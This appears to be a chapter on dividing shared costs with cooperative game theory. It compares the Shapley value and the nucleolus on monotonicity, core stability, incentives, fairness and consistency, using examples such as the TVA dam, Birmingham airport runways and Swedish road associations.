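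Under strong monotonicity, a manager's charge cannot rise when their division becomes more efficient, but the manager also needs to know how much it will fall. The table shows how five changes in a firm with three divisions affect the Shapley value.

| What changes | Division 1 | Division 2 | Division 3 | Actual total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every group that includes division 1 costs 30 less | −30 | 0 | 0 | −30 |
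| Only the total cost falls by 30 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −30 |
| Only division 1's stand-alone cost falls by 30 | −10 | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| Only the cost of serving 2 and 3 without 1 rises by 30 | −10 | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| Division 1's stand-alone cost and the cost of serving 1 and 3 both fall by 30 | −15 | +15 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, manager 1 has the right incentive, because any improvement that costs less than 30 is worth making for both the manager and the firm. This case best supports Young's argument, and it covers savings such as a cheaper machine that only division 1 uses.

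In the second row, manager 1 may have found a way to make all three divisions work together more cheaply, but keeps only a third of the 30 saved. If finding it takes effort worth 20 to the manager, the manager won't bother, although the firm would be better off by 10. No change of formula can solve this if any of the three managers might have found the saving, because giving each of them the full incentive would mean lowering all three charges by 30, a total of 90, when the cost has fallen by only 30. A fixed joining order would give the whole saving to the division that joins last, which is a good incentive only if head office knows in advance which manager to put last.

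The third row is worse for the argument. The firm doesn't run division 1 on its own, so no actual cost falls, yet the division pays 10 less and the other divisions make up the difference. A manager could justify spending up to 10 to get a cheaper quotation from an outside supplier that the firm will never use. One can defend the lower charge as fair, because division 1 now gives up a better alternative by staying in the joint arrangement, but it is misdirected as an incentive to cut costs.

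In the fourth row, manager 1 sabotages divisions 2 and 3 by withholding know-how that would help them operate on their own. This raises their cost of operating without division 1, so division 1's marginal cost of joining them falls. Strong monotonicity treats this fall the same as one caused by an improvement in efficiency. Young's account avoids the case by assuming that managers control only the costs of groups they belong to.

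Strong monotonicity rules out penalties for efficiency, but it doesn't make managers put in the right amount of effort or direct that effort at costs the firm actually pays.

### Groups that manipulate the figures

The change in the last row of the table requires two managers to cooperate. Divisions 1 and 2 could agree to record 30 of their joint cost as caused by division 2 alone, without changing what they cost together. Division 1 then pays 15 less and division 2 pays 15 more, so the pair gains nothing. Division 3's share doesn't change.

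Basteck and Huettner call a rule reallocation-proof if no group can lower its members' combined charge by moving costs around internally, without changing its own total cost or what outsiders add to the cost of any of its subgroups. They prove that, except when there are exactly two users, the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies this condition, weak coalitional monotonicity, efficiency, symmetry and the dummy condition. Every efficient and strongly monotonic rule is also reallocation-proof and satisfies weak coalitional monotonicity, so an axiom about individual managers also protects against some collusion. The nucleolus satisfies all the other conditions but is not reallocation-proof. Basteck and Huettner conclude that core rules such as the nucleolus protect against groups that would leave, while the Shapley value protects against groups that stay and alter the figures.

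The protection has a limit, which they illustrate with three advertising services that share credit for winning customers. Email advertising scores −10 by itself, because people see it as spam, but 40 together with search advertising. Suppose the managers of email and search reclassify 12 of their joint successes as due to email alone. If the score for email with display advertising also rises by 12, as it should, email gains 6 and search loses 6. If the managers can leave that score unchanged, display seems to add 12 less to email than before. Email then gains 4, while search and display each lose 2, so email and search together gain 2. Similarly, divisions 1 and 2 together pay 5 less in the third row of the table.

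According to another of their theorems, which again excludes the two-user case, equal division is the only rule that also prevents this second kind of manipulation. It is immune because the only figure it uses is the total cost. But it charges dummy users, so complete protection against such groups requires giving up the dummy condition.

### When only the divisions know what a service is worth

All of these results assume that the cost game is known and that the decision to provide the service has already been made. In practice, head office often has to ask the divisions what a service is worth to them before deciding how much of it to buy. Shubik hoped that a good allocation rule could reward honesty, but he also warned that cost games are in general not adequate for studying auditing and enforcement when information is incomplete.

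In a chapter of Young's book, the economist Theodore Groves considers a service such as a computing facility, which every division can use without leaving less for the others. Suppose it costs 30 and is worth 20 to division A and 12 to division B. The firm should buy it, because its total value, 32, is more than its cost. Either division alone would need the whole facility, so the Shapley value charges each 15. Division B would pay 15 for something worth 12, so its manager does better to report that the facility is worth nothing to the division, and the firm doesn't buy it.

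Groves had found in 1973 how to make truthful reporting each division's best strategy. Each division pays the cost of the service minus the value that the others report, plus an amount that depends only on the others' reports. If the others report truthfully, division A is left with the net benefit to the whole firm minus an amount A cannot influence. Even if they don't, A can do no better than report its true value. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in 1977 that any method that always makes truthful reporting the best strategy and leads to the best decisions is equivalent to one of Groves's methods.

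The chapter's main theorem, which Groves credits to Green and Laffont, Leonid Hurwicz and Mark Walker, is that no such method always recovers the cost exactly. Four cases are enough to show why when there are two divisions. Before the extra amounts are added, the charges in the example are 30 − 12 = 18 and 30 − 20 = 10, which total 2 less than the cost. This shortfall always equals the firm's net benefit from buying, so the extra amounts must add up to that benefit to recover the cost exactly.

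| Value to A | Value to B | Decision | Extra amounts must add up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | Don't buy | 0 |
| 12 | 20 | Buy | 2 |
| 20 | 12 | Buy | 2 |
| 20 | 20 | Buy | 10 |

A's extra amount depends only on B's value, and B's only on A's, so the top and bottom rows together contain the same four extra amounts as the two middle rows. But these amounts would have to add up to 10 in the top and bottom rows and to 4 in the middle rows.

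A firm must therefore give up exact cost recovery, honest reporting or the best decision. Groves thinks that dividing the full cost is the wrong method if good decisions are the main aim. A firm that knows how likely the different values are can at least set the extra amounts to recover the cost on average. The impossibility applies to any efficient rule, so it is no reason to prefer the nucleolus or equal division to the Shapley value.

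The firm can do more if it can exclude a division that doesn't pay. Young describes an auction in which users bid for a fixed level of service, the organiser serves the set of users whose total bids exceed the cost of serving them by the most, and those users pay what they bid. With the TVA costs, suppose the dam is worth 125,000 to navigation, 150,000 to flood control and 275,000 to power. If all three bid these amounts, any one of them could bid 10,000 less and still be served. If they bid 45,214, 117,274 and 250,096, none of them could do this. These bids add up to 412,584, and no group of bidders can change its bids so that all its members gain.

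Young proved that such an equilibrium always exists when serving two groups together never costs more than serving them apart. The auction then chooses the best set of users and covers the cost, sometimes with money left over. It doesn't make users bid honestly, since all three in the example bid less than the dam is worth to them. It also doesn't lead to the Shapley value, because the bids are the charges for a single joining order, with power first and navigation last.

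## Is it fair to charge people only for the costs they add?

Incentives only partly justify strong monotonicity, because coalitional monotonicity already protects a manager who cuts costs alone. Young also makes an ethical argument that doesn't depend on how people will behave. *Individual contribution and just compensation*, first published in 1988, starts from a perfectly competitive market, where a labourer's wage equals their marginal product. People who accept competitive markets need not ask whether that wage is just, but Young observes that reward in proportion to contribution appeals to people for its own sake. He asks what it would mean when people cooperate instead of competing.

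### Contributions that don't add up

If everyone is given or charged exactly what they add to the whole, the amounts rarely equal the total. Behrle (2025), in *Desert and Economic Interdependence*, cites an example by the philosopher Robert Northcott. One fertiliser adds 2 inches to a plant's height, another adds 4, and the two together add 14. Without the first the plant would lose 10 inches, and without the second it would lose 12, so their contributions sum to 22 inches, though the plant gained only 14. With costs, the sum is usually too small. If each of the TVA dam's three purposes paid only the cost it added, the payments would cover less than half of the total.

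Scaling these three payments up until they cover the total would make each user's charge depend on the costs the other users add. Navigation would be charged 98,206. If barges then needed the bigger lock, which adds 6,000 to every scheme that serves navigation, navigation's charge would rise by 11,194, almost twice the added cost, while flood control would pay 1,212 less and power 3,983 less.

Young's marginality principle requires less than paying everyone their marginal product. A user's charge may depend only on what that user adds to each possible group, but it need not equal any marginal cost. Efficiency and symmetry then determine the amounts. The fertilisers, for example, get credit for 6 and 8 inches.

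The result looks most natural at an airport. Young reports runway costs and landings at Birmingham in 1968–69, from a study by Littlechild and Thompson. A runway long enough for the smallest aircraft, the Fokker Friendship, cost 65,899 pounds a year, and one long enough for the largest, the Boeing 707, cost 117,676. If each of the 13,572 landings is a user, the Shapley value charges each one an equal share of the cost of every stretch of runway it needs. All the landings split the first 65,899 pounds, at 4.86 each. Landings by aircraft larger than the Fokker split the next 10,826, and so on. Only the 22 Boeing landings need the final stretch, which cost 2,236, so each pays 101.64 for it and 162.24 in all.

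Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Potential, Value, and Consistency*, make marginal contributions add up in another way. They prove that there is only one function, which they call the potential, that gives each game a single number so that users' marginal contributions to this number always add up to the total cost. These contributions are the Shapley charges. For the TVA, the potential is 496,975 with all three purposes and 379,146 without navigation, so navigation's charge is 117,829. Symmetry is not a separate assumption here, because one function measures everyone's contribution. But the potential is not a cost that anyone incurs, so this is a mathematical reason for the Shapley value rather than a moral one.

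### Marginality or additivity?

Additivity leads to the same rule and has some moral content of its own. Suppose two villages share a treatment plant and a pipeline and divide the costs in proportion to what each would pay alone.

| | A alone | B alone | Both | A's charge | B's charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment plant | 10 | 30 | 32 | 8 | 24 |
| Pipeline | 30 | 10 | 36 | 27 | 9 |
| One combined account | 40 | 40 | 68 | 34 | 34 |

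With separate accounts, village A pays 35 and village B pays 33, but with combined accounts each pays 34. Whoever decides whether to combine the accounts can therefore shift 1 from A to B. An additive rule prevents this because each village's total charge is the same either way. The Shapley value is additive, and it charges each village 34 in both cases.

This defence of additivity matters only if someone can choose between separate and combined accounts, which nobody can do when an organisation always divides a single total. Marginality applies even with a single account. If the charge for power rises although power adds the same costs as before, nobody can justify the increase by pointing to a cost that power causes. That complaint is a better reason for an axiom than convenience in book-keeping. But marginality is no safer from objection than additivity, since any efficient and symmetric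 rule that satisfies marginality is also additive.

### Is a contribution one's own doing?

The cost a user adds depends on who the other users are. *Fair Compensation* (Stovall, 2021) studies a related problem, in which a firm assigns its workers to the tasks that maximise total output and then divides that output among them. One example is a car dealership that assigns salespeople to shifts.

Suppose Ann could sell 10 cars on the weekend shift or 4 on the weekday shift, while Ben could sell 9 or 4. The dealership sells the most cars, 14, with Ann on weekends and Ben on weekdays. Ann then improves and could sell 6 on the weekday shift. The dealership now sells the most, 15, with Ann on weekdays and Ben on weekends. The table shows each person's pay, measured in cars, under the three rules that Stovall compares.

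| Rule | Ann before | Ben before | Ann after | Ben after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own sales | 10 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Equal pay | 7 | 7 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Shapley value | 7.5 | 6.5 | 8 | 7 |

Paying people for their own sales is the most literal way to reward contribution, but here it cuts Ann's pay because she improved. It also pays her less than Ben, although she is better at both shifts. Stovall gives examples of both faults.

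He derives each rule from a different principle. Equal pay is the only efficient and symmetric rule under which pay stays the same whenever a change in one worker's productivity doesn't affect total output. Paying workers for their own sales is the only efficient rule under which the remaining workers' pay doesn't change when some workers leave and take their tasks with them. If several assignments are equally good, this rule averages over them. The Shapley value is the only efficient rule under which any two workers affect each other's pay by the same amount.

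The first of these principles conflicts with marginality. If Ann could sell 10.8 cars at weekends instead of 10, she would still work weekdays and the total would still be 15, but the Shapley value would move 0.4 from Ben to Ann for sales she will never make. Whether that is fair depends on whether people's contributions include what they could do elsewhere in the firm, as marginality assumes. Ben's raise in the table poses a similar question. He has not changed, but he gets 0.5 more because Ann's improvement means he now adds 5 to what she could sell alone, up from 4.

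Behrle uses this kind of dependence to argue against reward by contribution. His premise is that people can deserve something only on the basis of facts about themselves. In a complex economy, he says, the size of a worker's marginal product is mostly a fact about other workers.

In Behrle's main example, a hundred workers build a house of mud and thatch that multiplies whatever is put inside it by a hundred. Each brings a little material, and the house would still have been built if any one of them had been absent. Then 99 workers each put in one bushel of wheat and the last puts in ten, which gives 10,900 bushels. Without the last worker there would be 1,000 fewer bushels, and without any other worker 100 fewer, so rewarding workers by marginal product gives the last worker ten times as much as each of the others. Behrle finds this too unequal because they all built the house equally. Their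 building work earns nothing because no single worker was needed to build the house.

This objection is much weaker against the Shapley value, which also counts what workers add to smaller groups. Suppose any 51 workers can build the house. A worker who joins 50 others then makes the house possible, and the Shapley value credits the worker for that. The last worker gets 554.5 bushels and each of the others 104.5, a ratio of about 5 to 1. Behrle suggests that giving the group about half the credit for each worker's marginal product would make the shares about half as unequal, which is close to this result.

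Behrle also considers the Shapley value but rejects it for a whole economy. It would require knowing what an investment bank analyst would contribute as the first or thousandth person in the economy, when that job can exist only if many other people do theirs. He is right about economies, but the objection is weaker for a dam. Engineers can estimate the cost of a river scheme for navigation alone, because someone could build one. Divisions of a firm fall in between, since it is hard to say what a legal department would cost without the rest of the company.

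Users also affect each other's charges equally, which is Stovall's principle applied to costs. In the TVA case, navigation's charge is 44,321.5 lower because power takes part, and power's charge is 44,321.5 lower because navigation does, so neither gains more than the other from the arrangement between them.

### Causing a cost and being responsible for it

The wider dispute is whether marginal productivity is a standard of justice at all. Ellerman (2025), in *Marginal Productivity Theory versus the Labor Theory of Property*, quotes the economist Milton Friedman's ethical principle for a free market, "To each what he and the instruments he owns produces". Ellerman objects that only people can be responsible. A burglar's tools help to cause the burglary, but the court charges only the burglar. He adds that labour can't make a tractor without using up steel and rubber, so it is misleading to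 call the extra tractor the product of the extra labour. In law, one party, normally the employer, owns all the output and owes for all the inputs, so the workers don't own a share of the tractors.

The point about responsibility applies to cost games, though the one about steel and rubber doesn't, because c(S) already includes everything needed to serve the group S. Navigation adds to the cost of the dam, but it isn't a person and can't be responsible for anything, so a claim about fairness has to be about the people who would pay, such as barge owners or taxpayers. Ellerman applies the same criticism to customers. Economists who justify marginal-cost pricing may picture the buyer as using up a share of the firm's inputs, but the buyer doesn't owe any of the firm's debts.

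One reply is that people can take on responsibility for a cost by agreeing to share it. In the preface to his 1985 book, Young proposes to test a fairness principle by asking whether it is compelling enough that parties with different interests would voluntarily agree to apply it, rather than basing fairness on desert. Ellerman's own proposal also leaves a role for cost-allocation rules. He argues that the people who work in a firm should jointly own its output and jointly owe for its inputs, but they would still have to divide the result among themselves.

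A harder problem is that marginality treats owning something as a contribution. Mulligan (2018), in *Justice and the Meritocratic State*, argues that income should follow people's meritorious contributions, provided everyone has had an equal opportunity. Behrle quotes Mulligan's illustration of the Shapley value, in which a capitalist owns tools, and neither the tools nor the workers can produce anything without the other. With the tools, one worker produces $10 of output and two together produce $17. The capitalist's Shapley value is $9 and each worker's is $4. If nobody owned the tools and any worker could use them, each worker would get $8.50.

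More than half of the product therefore depends on who owns the tools, and marginality gives us no way to judge whether the capitalist acquired them fairly. *The Principle of Merit and the capital-labour split* (2021) presents a related dilemma for people who defend capitalism as reward for contribution. The division between capital and labour in an idealised market may reflect contribution in one sense, but that sense isn't a plausible standard of merit. On a plausible standard, markets don't tend to reward contribution.

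The same problem can arise with shared costs. A town that already owns a good well has a low stand-alone cost, and so pays less for a joint water supply. That seems fair if the town dug the well, but less fair if it took the well from its neighbour.

### Why should every order count equally?

Marginality doesn't determine how much weight each marginal cost gets. The Shapley value weights every order of joining equally because of symmetry, which is a principle of impartiality, not desert. A weighted Shapley value that counts navigation double also satisfies marginality, and it would cut navigation's TVA charge by nearly 20,000. That much of the charge therefore depends on the choice of weights, not on any idea about contribution.

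History could be a reason for unequal weights. If an airport built its runway for large aircraft and small ones began to land there years later, the small ones added nothing to its cost. One could argue that they should pay nothing, as they would under a fixed joining order with the large aircraft first. The case for equal weights is that the small aircraft would otherwise have to pay for their own runway, and that free use for latecomers would reward waiting. This case is persuasive when the users plan a facility together, but less so when the early users took a risk that the latecomers avoided, which a cost game does not include.

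### What the cost game leaves out

A cost game also leaves out what the service is worth to each user. Young accounts for this by replacing the cost game with a benefit game, in which the value of a group is the greatest net benefit from serving some or all of its members. The table compares the charges when the Shapley value divides the cost with the charges when it divides the net benefit. It takes the dam's worth to each purpose from the auction example (125,000 for navigation).

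| | Navigation | Flood control | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of the cost game | 117,829 | 100,756.5 | 193,998.5 |
| Charges from the benefit game (rounded) | 98,405 | 102,455 | 211,725 |

Navigation pays about 19,400 less in the second case. A separate navigation scheme would cost 163,520, which is more than its benefits are worth, so navigation no longer gets a high charge based on a project that nobody would build. Strong monotonicity still applies, but to the net benefit that users add, which is easier to distort than cost.

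Need and ability to pay are harder to include. Suppose a poor village in the hills is expensive to supply with water. Under marginality, the other users cannot lower its charge on the grounds that it is poor. The usual reply is that a cost-allocation rule should divide costs and the government should help poor people through taxes and grants. This is reasonable where such help exists, but where it doesn't, the village may go without water even though its charge reflects exactly the costs it adds.

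A rule can account for players' size through weights. Shubik describes adding weights to the game that reflect each player's importance, and he cites work that did this for the costs of a defence system. The weights must be justified from outside the cost game.

Leaving information out is sometimes an advantage. Shubik gives an example in which two players can gain 10 by cooperating and each can hold the other to nothing, but player 1 would lose 1,000 by holding player 2 to nothing. The game in its usual form includes only the 10 and the two zeros, so a symmetric rule gives each player 5. Shubik presents this as a defect because it hides that player 1's threat is not credible. Credibility matters for predicting a bargain, but a fair rule has good reason to ignore whose threat is more credible.

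The cost game also takes the list of users as given, although that list is a choice. Young's travelling mathematician has a single fare of $540 to divide. Separate trips would cost $120 to New York, $180 to Boston and $420 to Chicago. Trips to two cities would cost $180 for New York and Boston, $480 for New York and Chicago, and $510 for Boston and Chicago. If she gives two lectures in New York, three in Boston and one in Chicago, the Shapley value divides the fare as follows.

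| Who counts as a user | New York | Boston | Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three sponsors | $60 | $105 | $375 |
| The six lectures | $52 | $123 | $365 |

Boston pays $18 more if the users are lectures rather than sponsors, although its second and third lectures add nothing to the fare. Both rows satisfy efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity, and the mathematician and her sponsors have to decide which users to count before these axioms can help them. Counting sponsors seems fairer if they are paying for visits, and counting lectures seems fairer if they are paying for teaching time.

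## Can a strongly monotonic rule always keep every group willing to join?

If navigation and power can build their own dam for less than the joint project charges them, they have a reason to leave. The main requirement that competes with strong monotonicity is therefore that a rule choose from the core whenever the core is not empty, so that no group pays more than its stand-alone cost. With three or more users, no rule can satisfy both requirements in every cost game.

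Ransmeier, whose 1942 study supplied the TVA figures, held that a method should not charge any purpose or group of purposes more than it would cost at another site. *Designing entry-monotone risk-sharing pools* (2026) applies the same condition to insurance pools and calls it "a strong yet natural participation constraint".

Young pairs this test with another, under which every group must pay at least what it adds to the cost of serving everyone else. The two are equivalent when the charges add up to the total cost, because if one group pays 100 more than it would cost to serve alone, the remaining users pay 100 less than they add. So the core is justified both because it gives groups a reason to join and because it prevents one group from subsidising another. Young and colleagues note that the objection to subsidies applies even when joining is compulsory.

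### A conflict with three users

The Shapley value for the TVA dam is in the core at the original total cost, but not when the total is 515,000. It then charges navigation 151,967.67, flood control 134,895.17 and power 228,137.17. Navigation and power together pay 380,104.83, although a dam for just those two would cost 378,821. They pay 1,283.83 more than they would on their own because flood control pays that much less than the 136,179 it adds to the total cost.

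The shortfall comes from a single order of joining. When power joins first, flood control second and navigation last, flood control pays only 117,274, compared with at least 136,179 in each of the other five orders.

The conflict occurs only within a narrow range of totals, from 513,074 to 519,647. The Shapley value is outside the core once the total exceeds the lower figure, and above the higher one the core is empty, so no rule could choose a core allocation.

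Young's theorem leaves other strongly monotonic rules available if planners give up symmetry, but Csóka and Pintér (2015) show in *On the Impossibility of Fair Risk Allocation* that none of them always stays in the core. If a strongly monotonic rule always chose from the core, we could apply it once for every way of renaming the users, translate the charges back to the original names, and average them. The averaged rule would treat interchangeable users alike and still be strongly monotonic. It would also stay in the core, because if no group overpays under any of the allocations, no group overpays under their average. By Young's theorem, the averaged rule would have to be the Shapley value, which is outside the core in the 515,000 game, so no such rule exists.

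### Young's proof with five users

Young proved that with five or more users, a rule that chooses from the core whenever it is non-empty cannot satisfy even coalitional monotonicity. His proof compares two cost games.

| Group served | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|
| Users 3 and 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Users 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Users 1, 3 and 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Users 2, 4 and 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Users 1, 2, 4 and 5 | 9 | 12 |
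| All five | 11 | 12 |
| Any other group | 12 | 12 |

Each user belongs to exactly three of the first five groups, so these groups' payments add up to three times the total charge. In the first game that is 33, which is also the sum of the groups' costs, 3 + 3 + 9 + 9 + 9. No group may pay more than its cost, so each must pay exactly its cost.

This determines every charge. Users 1, 2, 4 and 5 pay 9 of the 11, so user 3 pays 2. Users 3 and 5 together pay 3, so user 5 pays 1. Users 1 and 2 together pay 1, users 1 and 4 pay 7, and users 2 and 4 pay 8, so the only core allocation is (0, 1, 2, 7, 1).

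In the second game the limits add up to 36, which is three times 12, so each group again pays exactly its cost. User 3 pays nothing and user 5 pays 3. Together, users 1 and 2 pay 3, users 1 and 4 pay 9, and users 2 and 4 pay 6, so the only core allocation is (3, 0, 0, 6, 3).

Only two groups' costs have risen, and users 2 and 4 belong to both. Coalitional monotonicity therefore requires that neither pay less, but each pays 1 less. Adding dummy users, who pay nothing in any core allocation, extends the result to more users.

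The last row of the table differs from Young's version, which gives every other group the cost of the cheapest listed group that contains it. In his version, the cost of serving users 1 and 5 also rises, and because user 2 is not in that group, coalitional monotonicity no longer applies to user 2 at that step. Keeping the costs in the last row at 12 avoids this problem without changing either core, because no group pays more than 12 in either allocation.

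### Four users are enough

Housman and Clark (1998), in *Core and monotonic allocation methods*, extended the impossibility to four users. They also showed that infinitely many core rules satisfy coalitional monotonicity with three users. So with three users, the core conflicts with strong monotonicity but not with coalitional monotonicity, which is weaker.

*Monotonic core solutions* (Arin, 2010) gives a short proof using an example with four users. In terms of costs, suppose a facility costs 12 and can serve one user by day and another by night. Users 1 and 2 need it by day, and users 3 and 4 by night. Serving one user, or one day user and one night user, costs 12. Serving any other group, including all four users, costs 24.

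Now suppose that users 2, 3 and 4 find a timetable that lets them share one facility, which cuts their group's cost from 24 to 12. In the core, user 1 must pay at least 24 − 12 = 12 and cannot pay more than 12. Users 1 and 3 can serve themselves for 12, so user 3 pays nothing. The same argument applies to user 4, so user 2 pays the remaining 12.

By coalitional monotonicity, a fall in the cost of serving users 2, 3 and 4 cannot raise user 2's charge, so user 2 must have paid at least 12 before the change. The same argument applies to each of the other users, with the cost falling for a different group of three. All four users must therefore have paid at least 12 each, or 48 in total, for facilities that cost 24.

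### Weaker requirements

One way out might be to accept allocations outside the core if they are stable in a looser sense. Morton Davis and Michael Maschler's bargaining set contains the core and is never empty when joint supply costs no more than separate supply. One user can object to another by naming a group that excludes the other and could serve itself on better terms. The objection fails if the other user can name a group, without the objector, whose members would pay no more than they do now and no more than the objector offered any of them. An allocation belongs to the bargaining set if every objection fails.

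Izquierdo and Rafels, in *Coalitionally Monotonic Set-solutions for Cooperative TU Games*, prove that with four or more users, no rule that chooses from the bargaining set satisfies coalitional monotonicity. The impossibility remains even for rules that return several allocations instead of one. They quote Maschler's conclusion that people who insist on a single outcome in the core must accept some failures of monotonicity, while people who consider monotonicity essential must sometimes discard the core.

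Arin weakens monotonicity instead. A core rule has no choice over the charges in Young's example, so it seems unreasonable to blame the rule for them. Arin first requires a rule to be monotonic only when the cores of the two games contain a pair of allocations, one from each, that would allow it. The day and night example shows that no core rule can meet even this requirement, because core allocations can satisfy monotonicity for each of the four changes separately but not for all four together. His weaker version allows a failure on one change only if that change belongs to a set for which core allocations cannot satisfy monotonicity throughout, but could if that change were removed. Arin leaves open whether any core rule meets this standard in every game with a non-empty core. The nucleolus and the per capita nucleolus do not meet it.

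Some classes of games avoid the conflict. Arin and Feltkamp (2012), in *Coalitional games*, describe monotonic core rules for games in which one user has a veto, meaning that no group saves anything without that user, such as the owner of the only suitable dam site. Some core rules, such as the per capita nucleolus, also raise every charge in a simple overrun. *Monotonicity and Weighted Prenucleoli* shows that a nucleolus with this property keeps it when its weights change slightly.

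### Dividing a bank's risk

Csóka and Pintér study how a bank divides the capital it holds against losses among its divisions. They use coherent measures of risk, under which a combined portfolio is never riskier than the sum of its parts. The core is then never empty, so a stable division of the risk always exists. Still, no strongly monotonic rule always selects a stable division.

They rebuild Young's two games from the profits of five divisions in 19 possible situations, measuring risk by the worst outcome. The games differ only in that division 2 earns 3 less in one situation. The only core allocation credits division 2 with 1 when its profit is lower and with nothing when it is higher. A division that knew this would benefit from performing worse, or from reporting that it had.

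The conflict also arises without contrived numbers. Csóka and Pintér cite simulations by Balog and colleagues in which the Shapley value was outside the core in about 40–60% of randomly generated risk problems with three or four divisions. Real problems are not random, so this range is a poor guide to how often a particular bank would face the conflict, but it suggests that the TVA figures are not a rare exception.

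### When marginal costs fall

The conflict does not arise in concave (submodular) cost games, where a user's marginal cost never rises as the group grows. Young cites Shapley's 1971 proof that the core of a concave game contains the Shapley value.

In any order of joining, each member of a group S may join after both other members of S and outsiders. Because the game is concave, the member pays no more than they would if the outsiders were absent. Without outsiders, the members of S would pay exactly c(S) in total. So S pays at most c(S) in every order, and therefore also on average over all orders.

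The TVA game stays concave until the total reaches 496,095, but the Shapley value remains in the core up to 513,074, so concavity is sufficient but not necessary for the Shapley value to be in the core. The Skåne game is not concave, because unit K adds 2.26 million crowns to the cost of serving H and L but 5.73 million to the cost of serving A, H and L. Its Shapley value is outside the core because it charges H, K and L together more than it would cost to serve them on their own.

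For concave games, Young regards the Shapley value as "uniquely desirable" because it lies in the core and is both additive and strongly monotonic. The main core rules lack this combination of properties even for concave games. Arin gives an example in which six users share a gain in a convex game, which is equivalent to a concave cost game. The gain from full cooperation rises from 10 to 12, and the gain of the group without user 6 rises from 4 to 8. User 1 belongs to both groups, but the per capita nucleolus cuts user 1's share from 5 to 4.10. The Shapley value raises it from 2.33 to 2.80.

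### Runways and private roads

Airport runways are the standard example of concave costs. A group of landings needs a runway long enough for its largest aircraft, so one more landing adds either nothing or the cost of the extra length. The more landings there are already, the less likely a new one is to need extra length.

Littlechild and Thompson (1977), whose Birmingham figures Young uses, treated the runway as the shared property of a club of aircraft types. A few years earlier, Littlechild and Owen had shown in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case* that splitting the cost of each stretch of runway equally among the landings that need it gives the Shapley value. This rule had already been proposed for landing charges.

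The table compares the total Birmingham fees for 1968–69 under this rule with the yearly cost of a runway built only for the landings in question.

| Landings by aircraft up to the size of the | Number of landings | Fees paid (pounds) | Cost of their own runway (pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fokker Friendship | 42 | 204 | 65,899 |
| Viscount 800 | 9,597 | 54,244 | 76,725 |
| BAC 111 | 11,654 | 76,787 | 98,142 |
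| Comet 4B | 13,287 | 100,554 | 104,849 |
| Convair Coronado | 13,550 | 114,107 | 115,440 |
| Boeing 707 | 13,572 | 117,676 | 117,676 |

No group of smaller aircraft would gain from having its own runway. This follows even without the concavity argument, because a group never pays more than the full cost of any stretch it uses and pays nothing for the rest. The Boeings also do better by sharing. Their 22 landings pay 3,569 pounds, which is more than the 2,236 pounds they add to the cost but far less than the 117,676 pounds a runway for them alone would cost.

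Grahn-Voorneveld (2011), in *Sharing costs in Swedish road ownership associations*, extends the result to networks. In Sweden, associations of property owners run many private rural roads. Each stretch of road, and each special need such as a stronger surface, is its own airport problem. Under the Shapley value, no group overpays on any of these, so no group overpays in total, and the Shapley value of the whole network is in the core. In one of her examples, a farm shares the first part of a road with four summer cottages but is the only user that needs a stronger surface. The farm pays a fifth of the cost of the shared part and all of the extra cost of the stronger surface.

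The associations can force an owner to join if the road is essential to the property, so the threat of leaving means little there. The core matters instead because it rules out subsidies between neighbours.

### Consistency and the nucleolus

Young's main argument for the nucleolus, apart from its being in the core, is that it is consistent. Consistency means that an allocation should still look fair to any subgroup that reconsiders how to divide its own part of the bill while everyone else's charges stay fixed.

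To make this precise, let x be the allocation and T the subgroup. The reduced cost of a smaller group S within T is the lowest value of

c(S ∪ R) − Σ xⱼ, where the sum runs over the members j of R,

among all groups R of users outside T, including the empty group. In other words, S may bring in outsiders as long as it collects only the charges they already pay. The reduced cost of T itself is what its members now pay in total. A rule is consistent if, when applied to this smaller game, it gives the members of T the same charges as before.

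In the 515,000 game, flood control pays 138,502.5 under the nucleolus. Fixing that charge leaves a game between navigation and power. Navigation could build alone for 163,520, but it is cheaper to build with flood control for 301,607 and collect 138,502.5 from it, for a net cost of 163,104.5. With only two users, the nucleolus and the Shapley value both divide the saving equally, so the check is easy.

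| | Nucleolus | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Flood control's charge, held fixed | 138,502.5 | 134,895.17 |
| Left for navigation and power | 376,497.5 | 380,104.83 |
| Navigation's reduced cost | 163,104.5 | 163,520 |
| Power's reduced cost | 228,867.5 | 232,474.83 |
| Navigation's new charge (old charge) | 155,367.25 (155,367.25) | 155,575 (151,967.67) |
| Power's new charge (old charge) | 221,130.25 (221,130.25) | 224,529.83 (228,137.17) |

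Under the nucleolus nothing changes. Under the Shapley value, reconsidering the split would move 3,607 from power to navigation.

A. I. Sobolev proved in 1975 that the nucleolus is the only efficient and symmetric rule that is consistent and covariant. Covariance means that if planners change the currency, the charges convert at the same rate, and if they include a cost that belongs to one user alone, that user's charge rises by that amount. The Shapley value is also efficient, symmetric and covariant, but it is not consistent.

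Young acknowledges a weak point of the theorem in a note. The definition treats T as a whole differently from its subgroups, since T may not look for a better deal with outsiders. Inside the core this makes no difference, because no better deal exists. Outside the core the different treatment seems arbitrary, so he finds the result most persuasive for games whose core is not empty.

Consistency also depends on what outsiders are assumed to pay. Sudhölter's *Axiomatizations of Game Theoretical Solutions for One-Output Cost Sharing Problems* characterises both the Shapley value and the nucleolus by consistency, but defines the reduced problem differently for each. In Hart and Mas-Colell's version, outsiders pay whatever the rule would charge them in the group that forms. If navigation builds with flood control but without power, flood control pays its Shapley charge for a dam serving those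 two, not its charge in the larger project. Navigation's reduced cost is then 162,150.5 and power's is 238,320. Splitting the saving equally between them gives exactly their Shapley charges, 151,967.67 and 228,137.17. Anyone who prefers the nucleolus for its consistency must therefore explain why flood control's charge should stay the same when its partners change.

### One decision or many

Young recommends the nucleolus for one-off investments and for setting public utility prices, and the Shapley value when planners allocate costs in parts or reallocate them periodically.

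The exception about utilities exists because of competition. Suppose a telephone company earns more from its long-distance calls than it would cost to provide them separately. A competitor could offer only those calls, charge less and still make a profit. The company would be left with only its local service, which would no longer cover its costs.

For one-off projects, the argument depends on timing, because groups compare the charges with their alternatives before they sign, and most of those alternatives are gone after construction. Divisions of a firm, by contrast, can't leave but face a new allocation every year, and a rule that is not monotonic can penalise them every time.

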